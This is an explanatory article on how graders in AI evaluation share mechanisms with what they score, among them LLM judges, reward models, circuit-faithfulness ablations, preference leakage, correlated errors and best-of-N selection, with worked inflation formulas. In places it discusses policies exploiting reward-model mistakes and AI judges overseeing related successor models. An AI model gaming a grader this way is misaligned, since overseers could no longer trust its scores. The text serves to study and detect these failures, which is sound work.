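# When the grader and the graded share a mechanism in AI evaluation

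## How an evaluation comes to share a mechanism with what it scores

An evaluation of an AI system needs a procedure that turns the system's output into a score. If the procedure works the same way as the system, a high score may mean very little. The simplest example is search. Researchers usually test a search method by running it on a set of queries and counting how many of the documents it returns appear on a list of relevant ones that people drew up by hand. *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (Dietz, 2026) describes a hypothetical test in which the relevant documents are instead defined as the top 20 results of BM25, a classic method that ranks documents by keywords. BM25 would then score perfectly even if all 20 documents were useless, and a method that replaced ten of them with documents readers found more helpful would score only one half.

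The *grader* assigns the score and can be a metric, a reward model, a language model or a person. The *candidate* is the system, single output or method that the grader scores. A *shared mechanism* is anything the two have in common that can make both wrong in the same way, and *inflation* is the part of the candidate's score that comes from the shared mechanism rather than from quality. In the search example, BM25 is both grader and candidate. If readers would call 12 of its 20 documents relevant, its score should be 60% instead of 100%, so the inflation is 40 points. The score alone doesn't show this inflation, so finding it requires asking the readers.

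### Three common cases

The most familiar case is a language model grading another language model. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that generates text, and an LLM judge is one prompted to score an answer or pick the better of two. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, call LLM judging the dominant way of evaluating language models. The judge and the model it grades are often closely related. Anthropic, for instance, used Claude Opus 4.7 to help assess its successor, Opus 4.8. According to *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Opus 4.7 summarised transcripts of Opus 4.8's training and scored how well the new model kept to Anthropic's written constitution. A variant of Opus 4.7 was also one of two investigators in the automated audits of Opus 4.8's behaviour.

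A second case arises in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual recipe. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a *reward model* to predict those preferences. Finally, they apply reinforcement learning. The language model, now called the *policy*, produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the reward model is only a proxy for what people prefer, and the policy can learn to exploit its mistakes. A developer who then reports the finished policy's reward as evidence of quality is relying on the *training grader*, the one whose scores shaped the policy. A *reference grader* is one the developer keeps out of training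 and selection and uses only to check the result.

The third case comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network. A network's components pass numerical signals, called activations, to one another. *Activation patching* tests whether a given activation matters. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes overwriting the activation with a corrupted one, typically from a run on a different input, and comparing the network's new output with the original. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns against confusing the two directions of the test. Putting a corrupted activation into a normal run shows whether the original activation was necessary for the behaviour. Putting a normal activation into a corrupted run shows whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. *Attribution patching*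 uses the network's gradients to estimate the same effects quickly.

An *ablation* replaces a signal to remove the information it carries. The replacement can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the signal from another input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats this last form as the same thing as activation patching. Researchers use these interventions to look for a *circuit*, a subset of the network's components and connections that they propose as the mechanism behind some behaviour. They then score the circuit by its *faithfulness*, which is how closely it reproduces the full network's output when they ablate everything outside it. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measure faithfulness mainly by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another,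 with the sign reversed so that higher is better.

Geng and colleagues point out that researchers use faithfulness both to search for circuits and to evaluate them. An ablation changes the inputs of the components that remain, so a circuit can score well because it works well with the replacement signals, whether or not the intact network computes its answer that way. If the search and the evaluation use the same ablation, the search will tend to find such circuits and the evaluation will tend to score them highly.

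### Forms of sharing

The grader and the candidate can be the same model. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a paper on the automatic evaluation of written reports, notes that circular judgments can arise by accident when the two share an underlying LLM or use similar prompts. For example, a company that buys its chatbot from one vendor and its evaluation tool from another may not know that both products call the same model.

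The grader and the graded model can also share an ancestor or training data. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, describes this risk when one GPT model grades clinical text written by another. The text may contain errors that GPT models systematically fail to recognise, and the judge then scores it highly because it lacks the same knowledge. Choosing a judge from another developer only partly helps because, as *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* observes, judges from different families still share pretraining corpora, the large bodies of text on which developers first train their models.

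Two models can work from the same rubric or perform the same operation even if they have nothing else in common. In most setups the judging prompt closely mirrors the prompt that produced the output, according to *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*. If both prompts name the same outdated medical guideline, the candidate follows it and the grader approves. An ablation used both to find a circuit and to score it is a shared operation, as is BM25 in Dietz's example.

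The remaining form of sharing arises when the grader's score shapes the candidate through training or selection. In training, a policy learns its habits from the reward model. Selection can have the same effect without changing any model. If a system writes a hundred answers and submits the one that a judge rates highest, it will tend to submit answers that this judge overrates. Dietz lists several ways judges are now used in the systems they may later score, including re-ordering search results and filtering or labelling training data.

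One evaluation may involve several of these at once. A reward model is commonly a language model with a different output layer, so it may be built from the same base model as the policy it is used to train.

A judge that shares a mechanism with the writer may inflate its scores, but whether it does has to be tested. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) compared judges on identical answers, some with errors the researchers had induced. Judges from the same model as the writer caught the errors about as often as other judges did, with a difference of half a percentage point (confidence interval −2.7 to +1.7). This counts against the blanket claim in *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* that circularity makes a judge ineffective. The result isn't conclusive, because the induced errors may differ from those the model tends to make on its own, which are the ones a related judge is most likely to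 miss.

### Three problems that look similar

Random grader error is a milder problem than a shared mechanism, because mistakes that are too generous and mistakes that are too harsh roughly cancel over enough answers. Errors from a shared mechanism tend to favour the related candidate consistently, so scoring more answers makes the result more precise without removing the bias. Other causes can also make a grader's error depend on which candidate it is scoring. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge that was meant to count falsehoods that AI agents asserted, but counted any statement incompatible with the facts, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. This miscounting was correlated with the experimental treatment, so it biased the comparison instead of adding noise to it. Better judges did not fix the problem, as labels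 from three capable ones reproduced it under the original scoring rule.

Some biases treat all candidates alike. A judge that favors length, for example, rewards every long answer, whoever wrote it. Norman and colleagues found very little length bias in 21 recent judges, with the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict below 0.011 for all of them, though under only one rubric. Where length bias exists, it can distort a ranking, but an evaluator can correct for it by comparing answers of equal length, without knowing the candidates' ancestry. The bias becomes a shared mechanism if developers train a policy on the judge's scores, because the policy will learn to write long answers.

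Test questions can also leak into a candidate's training data, so that it recalls the answers instead of working them out. The grader may still be right that the answers are correct. New questions fix this problem, but they don't remove a shared mechanism. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) lists leakage and circularity as separate threats. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) shows that circularity can inflate scores without leakage. It reports strong inflation in data from a search competition where a new collection and fresh queries ruled out leakage.

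### Older statements of the problem

In medicine, the BM25 mistake is called *incorporation bias*. Researchers measure a diagnostic test's accuracy by comparing its results with a reference standard, the best available judgment of who has the disease. The bias occurs when the test's own result forms part of that judgment. The Catalog of Bias gives the example of prostate-specific antigen (PSA). Some studies used PSA level as one of the criteria for deciding who had prostate cancer, which raised their estimates of how many cancers PSA detects.

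The overlap can be less direct. Worster and Carpenter (2008), in *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, discuss a study of children with shunts, tubes that drain fluid from around the brain. The study tested how well X-rays and CT scans detect a blocked or broken shunt, using the neurosurgeon's decision to operate as the reference standard. But the surgeons had almost certainly looked at the scans before deciding, so the study probably overestimated the scans' sensitivity, the share of real malfunctions that they catch. This bias matters most when a test looks excellent. Worster and Carpenter add that it did little damage here, because the scans performed poorly even with the bias.

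Psychologists found a form of the problem in which neither measure contains the other but both use the same method. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argue that every test combines a trait with a method and that both cause systematic variation in scores, so two tests can correlate just because they share a method. One of their examples is a 1937 experiment that measured hunger and thirst in laboratory animals with both an activity wheel and an obstruction box. On the wheel, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87, about as high as each measure's correlation with itself on a second occasion (0.83 for hunger and 0.92 for thirst), so the wheel scores barely distinguished the two drives. Hunger on the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger in the box, and the wheel seems to have measured mostly the animals' response to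 the wheel itself.

Campbell and Fiske's remedy was to measure several traits by several methods and compare the correlations. Their distinction between reliability and validity also applies directly to AI graders. *Reliability* is agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing by methods as similar as possible, and *validity* is agreement between two attempts by methods as different as possible. They saw the two as regions on a continuum, since methods can be more or less independent.

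### Why agreement and low variance do not reassure

Much of the evidence offered for a grader concerns its reliability, usually that it gives the same verdict when it scores the same answers again. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had test-retest reliability above 0.95 but also a severe position bias. Across trials that presented each pair of answers in both orders, the judges chose the first answer at rates 19 and 12.5 percentage points away from the even split expected of an unbiased judge. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, but worthless because its verdicts wouldn't depend on the quality of the answers. A shared mechanism is just as stable, because the shared weights or rubric are present on every run.

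Agreement between several graders is better evidence than a single grader's verdict only if they fail on different items. *Error correlation* measures how much more often two systems are wrong on the same items than their separate error rates imply. In panels made up entirely of Qwen3 models, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations between 0.944 and 0.972 on one benchmark, so a unanimous panel provided little more information than a single member. Mixing model families alone did not make the errors independent when the judges shared a prompt. The essay on Opus 4.8 raises the same doubt about Anthropic's assessment, where agreement between Opus 4.7 and its successor may reflect consistency within a family. Anthropic checked whether the judge gave higher scores to work labelled as Claude's, which can detect favouritism towards a name but would miss an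 error that both models make.

Agreement with people is the strongest of these defences, but it can also fail. Clarke and Dietz studied Umbrela, an LLM-based tool that grades how relevant a passage is to a query. Umbrela ranked the 60 best systems in the 2024 competition much as human graders did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.84 (1 means two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated). When Clarke and Dietz simulated every system using Umbrela to re-order its results before submitting them, tau fell to 0.63. Twelve systems then scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela as the grader, but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human graders, who had judged only 27 of the queries. Re-ordering also improved the results by human standards, so part of the rise in Umbrela's scores was real, but the size of that part can't be determined from Umbrela's scores alone. The original agreement with people was also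 real, but it held when few systems used such a judge, a situation Dietz expects to disappear as more developers build judges into their systems.

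## Calculating how much a shared mechanism inflates a score

An evaluator can calculate score inflation from a few measurable quantities. The calculation depends on whether the grader only misses the candidate's mistakes or also helped choose the output it scores.

### Mistakes that the grader misses

Suppose a judge marks each answer right or wrong, and the score is the share of answers that it passes. Some of the passed answers are right and the rest are mistakes that the judge missed, so:

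pass rate = (accuracy × rate of passing right answers) + (error rate × rate of passing wrong answers)

Epidemiologists have long used the same relation to correct disease rates estimated with imperfect tests, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) applies it to LLM judges.

Suppose a judge passes 95% of right answers from any model, 50% of wrong answers from a model related to it, and 20% of wrong answers from an unrelated model. A related model that is 70% accurate scores 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 81.5%, and an unrelated model that is 75% accurate scores 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 76.25%. The related model scores 5.25 points higher even though it is 5 points less accurate.

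The related model's score is 11.5 points above its accuracy. If the judge had passed only 20% of this model's wrong answers too, the model would have scored 72.5%, so the shared mechanism adds 9 points and the judge's ordinary errors add the other 2.5. The 9 points are the model's error rate (30%) multiplied by the difference between the two rates of passing wrong answers (30 percentage points). Weak models therefore gain the most, and a related model that was 95% accurate would gain only 1.5 points.

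A judge can also understate accuracy, because it rejects some right answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the accuracy at which the two kinds of error cancel. It is the rate of passing wrong answers divided by the sum of that rate and the rate of rejecting right ones. The judge overstates accuracy below this point and understates it above. For the judge in the example, the point is 91% for the related model and 80% for the unrelated one. If both models were 85% accurate, the judge would overrate the related one at 88.25% and underrate the unrelated one at 83.75%.

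*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) also points out that a judge can at worst pass every wrong answer, so the score can't exceed the true accuracy by more than the model's error rate. A model that is 70% accurate can gain at most 30 percentage points.

A difference as large as 50% against 20% means the judge's odds of passing a wrong answer are four times as high for the related model. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six models that read images check wrong answers to medical questions, some their own and some from the other five. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how easily each model's mistakes passed in general, they found that all six models were still more likely to pass their own mistakes, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. The example falls within that range, though a judge that is only related to the writer may show a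 smaller effect. By contrast, the half-point difference in *Eval-Pair Matrix* would inflate a 70% accurate model's score by less than 0.2 points.

The pass-rate equation holds exactly whenever every answer is either right or wrong, but an evaluator can still put the wrong numbers into it. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the chance of passing a wrong answer as a property of the individual answer, not of the checker. Some mistakes get through almost every time, and these may be the ones that a particular model tends to make. The evaluator should therefore measure the rate on the candidate's own mistakes, not on planted ones or another model's. The example also assumes that the judge treats right answers from both models alike, which the evaluator should check too.

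### How often two models are wrong together

For a judge that works out its own answer and compares, the rate of passing wrong answers depends on how far its errors overlap with the candidate's. Let p₁ and p₂ be the error rates of two models on the same questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on a share p₁·p₂ of the questions. If the errors are correlated, the overlap differs from this by the covariance of the errors, which is the correlation ρ multiplied by the two standard deviations. An event with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)), so:

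joint error = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁))·√(p₂(1−p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to pairs of models that judge the same false claims. The joint error can't exceed min(p₁, p₂), the smaller of the two error rates, because both models can't be wrong more often than the more accurate one is. It also can't fall below zero or p₁ + p₂ − 1, whichever is higher.

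If two models have error rates of 10% and 5%, their joint error rate is 0.5% when their errors are independent and about 2.5% at ρ = 0.3. Even this modest correlation makes shared mistakes about five times as common. The joint error rate can be at most 5%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.69. The correlation can't reach 1 because two models with different error rates can't be wrong on exactly the same questions.

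Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers and the model with the 5% error rate grades the other. The grader passes any answer that matches its own, so the candidate passes when both models are right or both are wrong. The candidate's score is therefore 1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2 × joint error.

| Overlap of errors | Joint error | Score of a candidate that is 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5% | 86% |
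| ρ = 0.3 | 2.5% | 89.9% |
| Maximum | 5% | 95% |

Each extra point of joint error adds two points to the score because the grader passes one more wrong answer and, since its total number of errors is fixed, rejects one fewer right answer. At ρ = 0.3 the score happens to be almost exactly the true accuracy. Someone who checked this candidate's score against human labels would find nothing wrong, yet an equally accurate candidate with independent errors would score four points lower.

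If the questions have more than two possible answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, so the grader marks fewer wrong answers as correct. Scores can still be inflated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took the most accurate model from each of several developers and used its answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key. These judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same developer. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the right answer as wrong.

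By the same formula, a less closely related grader may not help much if it makes more errors. If an evaluator replaces the grader above with one whose errors are half as correlated with the candidate's (ρ = 0.15) but twice as frequent (10%), the joint error is 2.35%, almost the same as before. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' tests, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

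The joint-error formula, like the pass-rate equation, is exact for a given set of questions, but a correlation measured on one set may not hold on another. Measuring the correlation also requires the right answers, because judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share, as Afrin and Shihab prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026).

### Picking the best of 16 outputs

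Now suppose a system writes 16 outputs and submits the one with the highest score, where each score is the output's quality plus an error. Assume the outputs are independent, quality and error are unrelated, and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A random output then scores 0 on average, and the grader has no bias for or against the system.

The variance of the score is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses this figure in the same kind of calculation. The winning output therefore scores about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average 1.25 of the winner's lead is higher quality and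 the other 1.25 is inflation.

More generally, quality's share of the gain is the variance of quality divided by the total variance of the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove this for normal errors in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calls this share the reliability of the score and gives the inflation as √(error variance × (1 − reliability)) × the expected maximum. If the error variance were 0.25 instead of 1, the winner would score about 1.97, including 0.39 of inflation. Inflation grows slowly with the number of outputs. With the original variances, going from 16 outputs to 100 raises it from 1.25 to about 1.77.

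A natural check is to score the winner with a second grader. Suppose that grader's errors also have a variance of 1 and correlate 0.6 with the first grader's. We can then split each grader's error into a common part with a variance of 0.6 and a separate part with a variance of 0.4. Of the 1.25 units of error in the winner's score, 0.75 come from the common part, so the second grader repeats them and gives a score of 1.25 + 0.75 = 2.0. This lower score may look like a successful correction, but changing the grader has removed only 40% of the inflation. A grader with independent errors would give 1.25, the true gain.

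The second grader also has to be reasonably precise. If its errors had twice the standard deviation and still correlated 0.6 with the first grader's, it would report about 2.75, more than the first grader reported.

Hu and Tang tested a similar model on systems that rewrite their own instructions. In each round a language model proposed four new versions, and the error in a version's score came from luck on a small set of test questions. They chose the version that scored best on some questions and measured it again on others. Across nine settings, the normal model's predictions of the share of the winner's lead that remained were off by an average of 0.064. With only 16 test questions, between 1% and 51% of the lead remained, so the half that remains in the example above is near the top of that range.

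Selection can inflate a score even when there is only one output to choose. Hu and Tang consider a change that makes a system worse by exactly one standard deviation of the measurement error. A developer who keeps the change only if it appears to help will usually reject it. When the developer keeps it, the measured effect is too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average, so the harmful change appears to be a gain of about half a standard deviation.

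### Where the selection calculation fails

The most common mistake is to use the correlation between score and quality across all prompts instead of within each prompt. When a system chooses among several answers to one prompt, only the differences between those answers matter. A judge's scores may reflect that answers to easy prompts are generally better than answers to hard ones, but this doesn't help it choose. In the normal model, the within-prompt correlation equals the fraction of the possible improvement that selection achieves. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. Its scores correlated 0.47 with the reference labels overall but only 0.27 within a prompt. Choosing by its scores achieved 21% of the possible improvement, which the within-prompt correlation predicts much better. Ties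 may explain the remaining shortfall, since the judge gave equal scores in 67% of pairwise comparisons.

The distribution of the grader's errors also matters. With normal errors, the quality of the selected output keeps rising as the system writes more outputs. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) consider other distributions when quality has an upper limit. With Laplace errors, which are extreme more often, quality rises to a plateau. If extreme errors are more common still, the output selected from a large enough set is no better than a random one, because its high score almost certainly comes from a large error. If the grader's errors are largest for poor outputs, even normal errors can make the selected output worse than a random one. Such failures were rare in the real answers that Gui and colleagues examined, and all of them occurred in code generation. Gao and colleagues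 had already observed true reward falling under heavy optimization, which the normal model rules out.

Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on the average inflation that does not require normal errors or independent outputs. If extreme errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution, the average inflation is at most √(2v·log K), where K is the number of outputs and v describes the spread of the errors. For 16 outputs and v = 1, this limit is about 2.35, nearly twice the inflation in the example.

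The calculation also covers only one round of selection on fresh questions. In Hu and Tang's experiments, systems reused the same 16 questions in every round. Once a system had kept one lucky version, its later gains were overstated by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 implied by the model for fresh questions, probably because each new version had to beat an already inflated score. The final score was still unreliable because it included the luck from earlier rounds.

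When a judge gives only a pass or a fail, as many do, selection can push the score to its maximum. The judge passes 81.5% of the answers from the related model that is 70% accurate. If each of the model's 16 answers to a question has an independent 70% chance of being right, at least one almost always passes, and the system scores nearly 100%. But only 66.5 out of every 81.5 passed answers are right, so the true accuracy rises from 70% to just 82%.

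In practice, a model's answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so choosing among them has less room to improve accuracy. Zhou had a small Qwen model write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and then judge them. Choosing programs by its verdicts raised the judge's pass rate from about 47% to 88%, but the share that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%, so almost all of the increase in the judge's pass rate was inflation.

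### When inflation changes a ranking

Inflation that is equal for all candidates does no harm if only their ranking matters. Arbuzov makes this point about bias in leaderboards, and it also applies to selection. If every system submits its best of 16 according to the same grader, and their outputs vary equally in quality and error, each score contains the same 1.25 units of inflation.

A pass-or-fail judge that treats both models equally also preserves their ranking, but it shrinks the difference between their scores. If the judge passed 95% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones from both models in the first example, the 75% accurate model would score 83.75% and the 70% accurate one 81.5%. The true lead of 5 points would shrink to 2.25, and an evaluator would need more than three times as many questions to detect it. Equal treatment also doesn't prevent errors when the score has to meet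 a fixed standard. If a model had to be 80% accurate before release, both models would pass even though their true accuracy is below 80%.

A ranking reverses when the difference in inflation is larger than the true difference in quality. In the first example, this happens when the judge passes more than 32.5% of the related model's wrong answers. If the judge passes 50% of them, as that example assumes, a related model that is only about 58% accurate would match the unrelated model's score, despite a true difference of almost 17 points.

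Selection can also reverse a ranking, and a second grader may not correct it. Suppose one system submits single outputs that average 1.5 in quality. A rival's outputs average 0, but it submits the best of 16, which raises the average quality of its submissions to 1.25. The first system is still better, but both graders rank the rival higher. The grader that made the selection gives the first system 1.5 and the rival 2.5, and the second grader, with its 0.6 correlation, gives them 1.5 and 2.0.

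Reversals also happen for other reasons. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions, where Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate. Both judges scored Gemma 3 lower than Qwen, Mistral Large by 12.7 points and Gemma 4 31B by 11.5 points. Favoritism towards a related model didn't cause this reversal, because Gemma 4 31B comes from the same family as the model it underrated and was about as far off as Mistral Large.

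## Finding what the grader and the graded have in common

Before running an evaluation, an evaluator can list what the grader shares with the candidate and then measure whether the two make the same mistakes. Neither step replaces the other, because a shared feature may do no harm, and two models may fail on the same questions even if they have nothing known in common.

### Tracing the links

The evaluator first lists the candidate's base model, the source of its training data, the reward model or judge that shaped it, any score used to select its outputs, and the origin of the test questions. The evaluator then makes the same list for the grader and looks for overlaps. Comparing model names alone can miss them. If a company trains an open Mistral model on answers from GPT-4o and then uses GPT-4o as the judge, the candidate learned how to answer from its judge, even though the two models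 come from different developers.

The model that generated the test material is easy to overlook. *RankJudge* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests LLM judges by having them compare model-generated conversations. When GPT-5.5 generated the conversations, it ranked second of 21 judges and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked 11th. When Opus 4.7 generated them using the same recipe, Opus 4.7 rose to third and GPT-5.5 fell to seventh. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first both times, so the choice of generator mostly affected the generator's own rank.

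A link of this kind doesn't always help the related model. *PADMÉ* (2026), a benchmark for models that evaluate AI agents, includes three evaluators that also generated some of the agent runs in the test. One was 9.1 percentage points more accurate on its own runs than on others, while the other two were 0.6 and 15.7 points less accurate on their own. These gaps mostly followed how hard each model's runs were for all the evaluators to judge.

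### Links through training data

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, study judges related to the model that generated the candidate's training data. They distinguish three relations between the judge and that model. The two can be the same model. One can inherit from the other, by being fine-tuned from it or trained on its outputs. Or the two can belong to the same family, like GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo.

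In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues used each set of answers to train a separate copy of a smaller "student" model, either Mistral 7B or Qwen 2.5 14B. They started with students that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so that data from other models would not interfere. The same three models then judged the students' answers in pairs on two standard benchmarks.

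The preference leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as the judge. For each student in a pair, Li and colleagues take its win rate from its own teacher and its average win rate from the two teachers:

excess = (win rate from own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

The score is the average of the two students' excesses. If the students are equally good, each might win 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other student's teacher does. Both excesses would then be (60 − 50)/50, so the score would be 20%.

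For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score depended on the relation between data generator and judge:

| Relation | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator had learned from the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator had learned from the judge, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

If two students are equally good, a score of 23.6% means that each wins about 62% of the time when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other student's teacher does.

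The inheritance results show that an evaluator may need to trace a model's training data back more than one generation. A Mistral model trained on the judge's answers wrote the training data for a second Mistral model. The second student never saw the judge's answers, but the judge's bias towards it was nearly as large as towards the first. The drop to 2.8% for a different series is harder to interpret, because the judges there were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and weaker judges may have less consistent preferences of any kind.

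The score can also miss a bias that both judges share, because it compares them with each other and not with people. For GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 it was close to zero (−0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students). This could mean that neither judge favoured its own student, or that both favoured the same features in both students' answers. The second explanation fits the other results better, since GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 each produced large scores when paired with Gemini.

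Leakage grew with the share of the training data that came from the judge's relative, and Li and colleagues found no clear threshold below which it disappeared. Leakage also depended on how the students learned from the teachers. When the teachers only stated which of two answers they preferred, and the students trained on those preferences, the leakage score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. When the students had no training and saw four of the teacher's answers as examples in their prompt, the score was −2.7%.

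Preference leakage is hard to detect by asking the judge. When Li and colleagues asked judges to identify text by their own students, the judges' accuracy was between 30% and 53%, around or below chance. Yet a small classifier trained to identify which of three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time, so the students' texts did contain recognisable traces of their teachers. A judge can evidently respond to these traces without being able to identify their source, so hiding the candidates' names won't remove the bias.

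Rewriting the answers gives a better clue. When another model rewrote them to remove their style but keep their meaning, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, while the score for LLaMA and Gemini fell only from 18.8% to 14.6%. An evaluator can run this check without training records, but a small change after rewriting doesn't rule out leakage, since much of the bias remained here.

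### Two measures of common mistakes

Developers rarely publish their training data, so the list of links will usually be incomplete. Kim and colleagues found an extreme case among the 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models, so only a comparison of their answers could have shown how alike they were.

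Kim and colleagues measure *agreement when both models err*, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. With four options per question, two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. On Helm, the average pair agreed 60% of the time. On a larger Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

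Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a different measure, *chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement* (CAPA). It compares how often two models give the same answer, right or wrong, with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and higher values mean they agree more. If the accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and every question has four options, the expected agreement is a₁·a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/3. The division by 3 reflects the assumption that independent models spread their mistakes evenly over the three wrong options.

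Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 such questions correctly. The expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If both are right on 70 questions and choose the same wrong answer on 6, the observed agreement is 0.76, so CAPA is (0.76 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.31. The table compares this pair with two others that have the same accuracy.

| Pair | Both right | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Agreement when both err | CAPA |
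|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 10 | 6 | 60% | 0.31 |
| B | 65 | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.08 |
| C | 73 | 13 | 3 | 23% | 0.31 |

Pairs A and B have the same agreement when both models err, although the models in A share twice as many wrong answers, because this measure doesn't account for how often both models are wrong. Pairs A and C have the same CAPA because CAPA also counts agreement on right answers.

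The difference matters if one model in each pair grades the other by comparing the other's answers with its own. The candidate would score 76 in pairs A and C and 68 in pair B, so CAPA ranks the pairs in the same order as their scores. But the grader would pass six wrong answers in pair A and only three in pair C. An evaluator who cares about undetected mistakes should report the number of shared wrong answers alongside either measure.

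CAPA can also use the probabilities that models assign to each option. Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions that have two options each. One model gives the first option probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 on the two questions, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The first option is right only on the first question. An older measure only checks whether the models are right or wrong on the same questions, so it gives them a perfect similarity of 1.

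For CAPA, the observed agreement is the chance that the models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its probabilities. This chance is 0.66 on the first question and 0.56 on the second, which averages 0.61. Each model gives the right option an average probability of 0.55, so the expected agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. CAPA is therefore 0.21, much lower than 1 because the models differ in how confident they are.

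Kim and colleagues say that CAPA may be preferable where such probabilities are available. They also point out that both measures have the weakness of treating all wrong answers alike. Some wrong answers are nearly right, and two good models may both choose the same one because they understood most of the question.

### Accuracy, developer and similarity

Both measures rise with accuracy. Kim and colleagues estimated how several features of a pair of models affect how often the two agree when both are wrong. On Helm, sharing a developer added 2.2 percentage points, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more than an average pair. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added about 5 points, while a shared developer added 6.6 and a shared base architecture 7.6.

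Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Kim and colleagues found the same trend. They used the same Hugging Face leaderboard, so the two studies aren't fully independent, but they also found the trend on Helm and in models' ratings of job applicants.

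Newer models show the same pattern across developers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared three Claude models with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family in an exploratory analysis. The two smaller Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, chose the same wrong answers as the GPT models more often than expected by chance.

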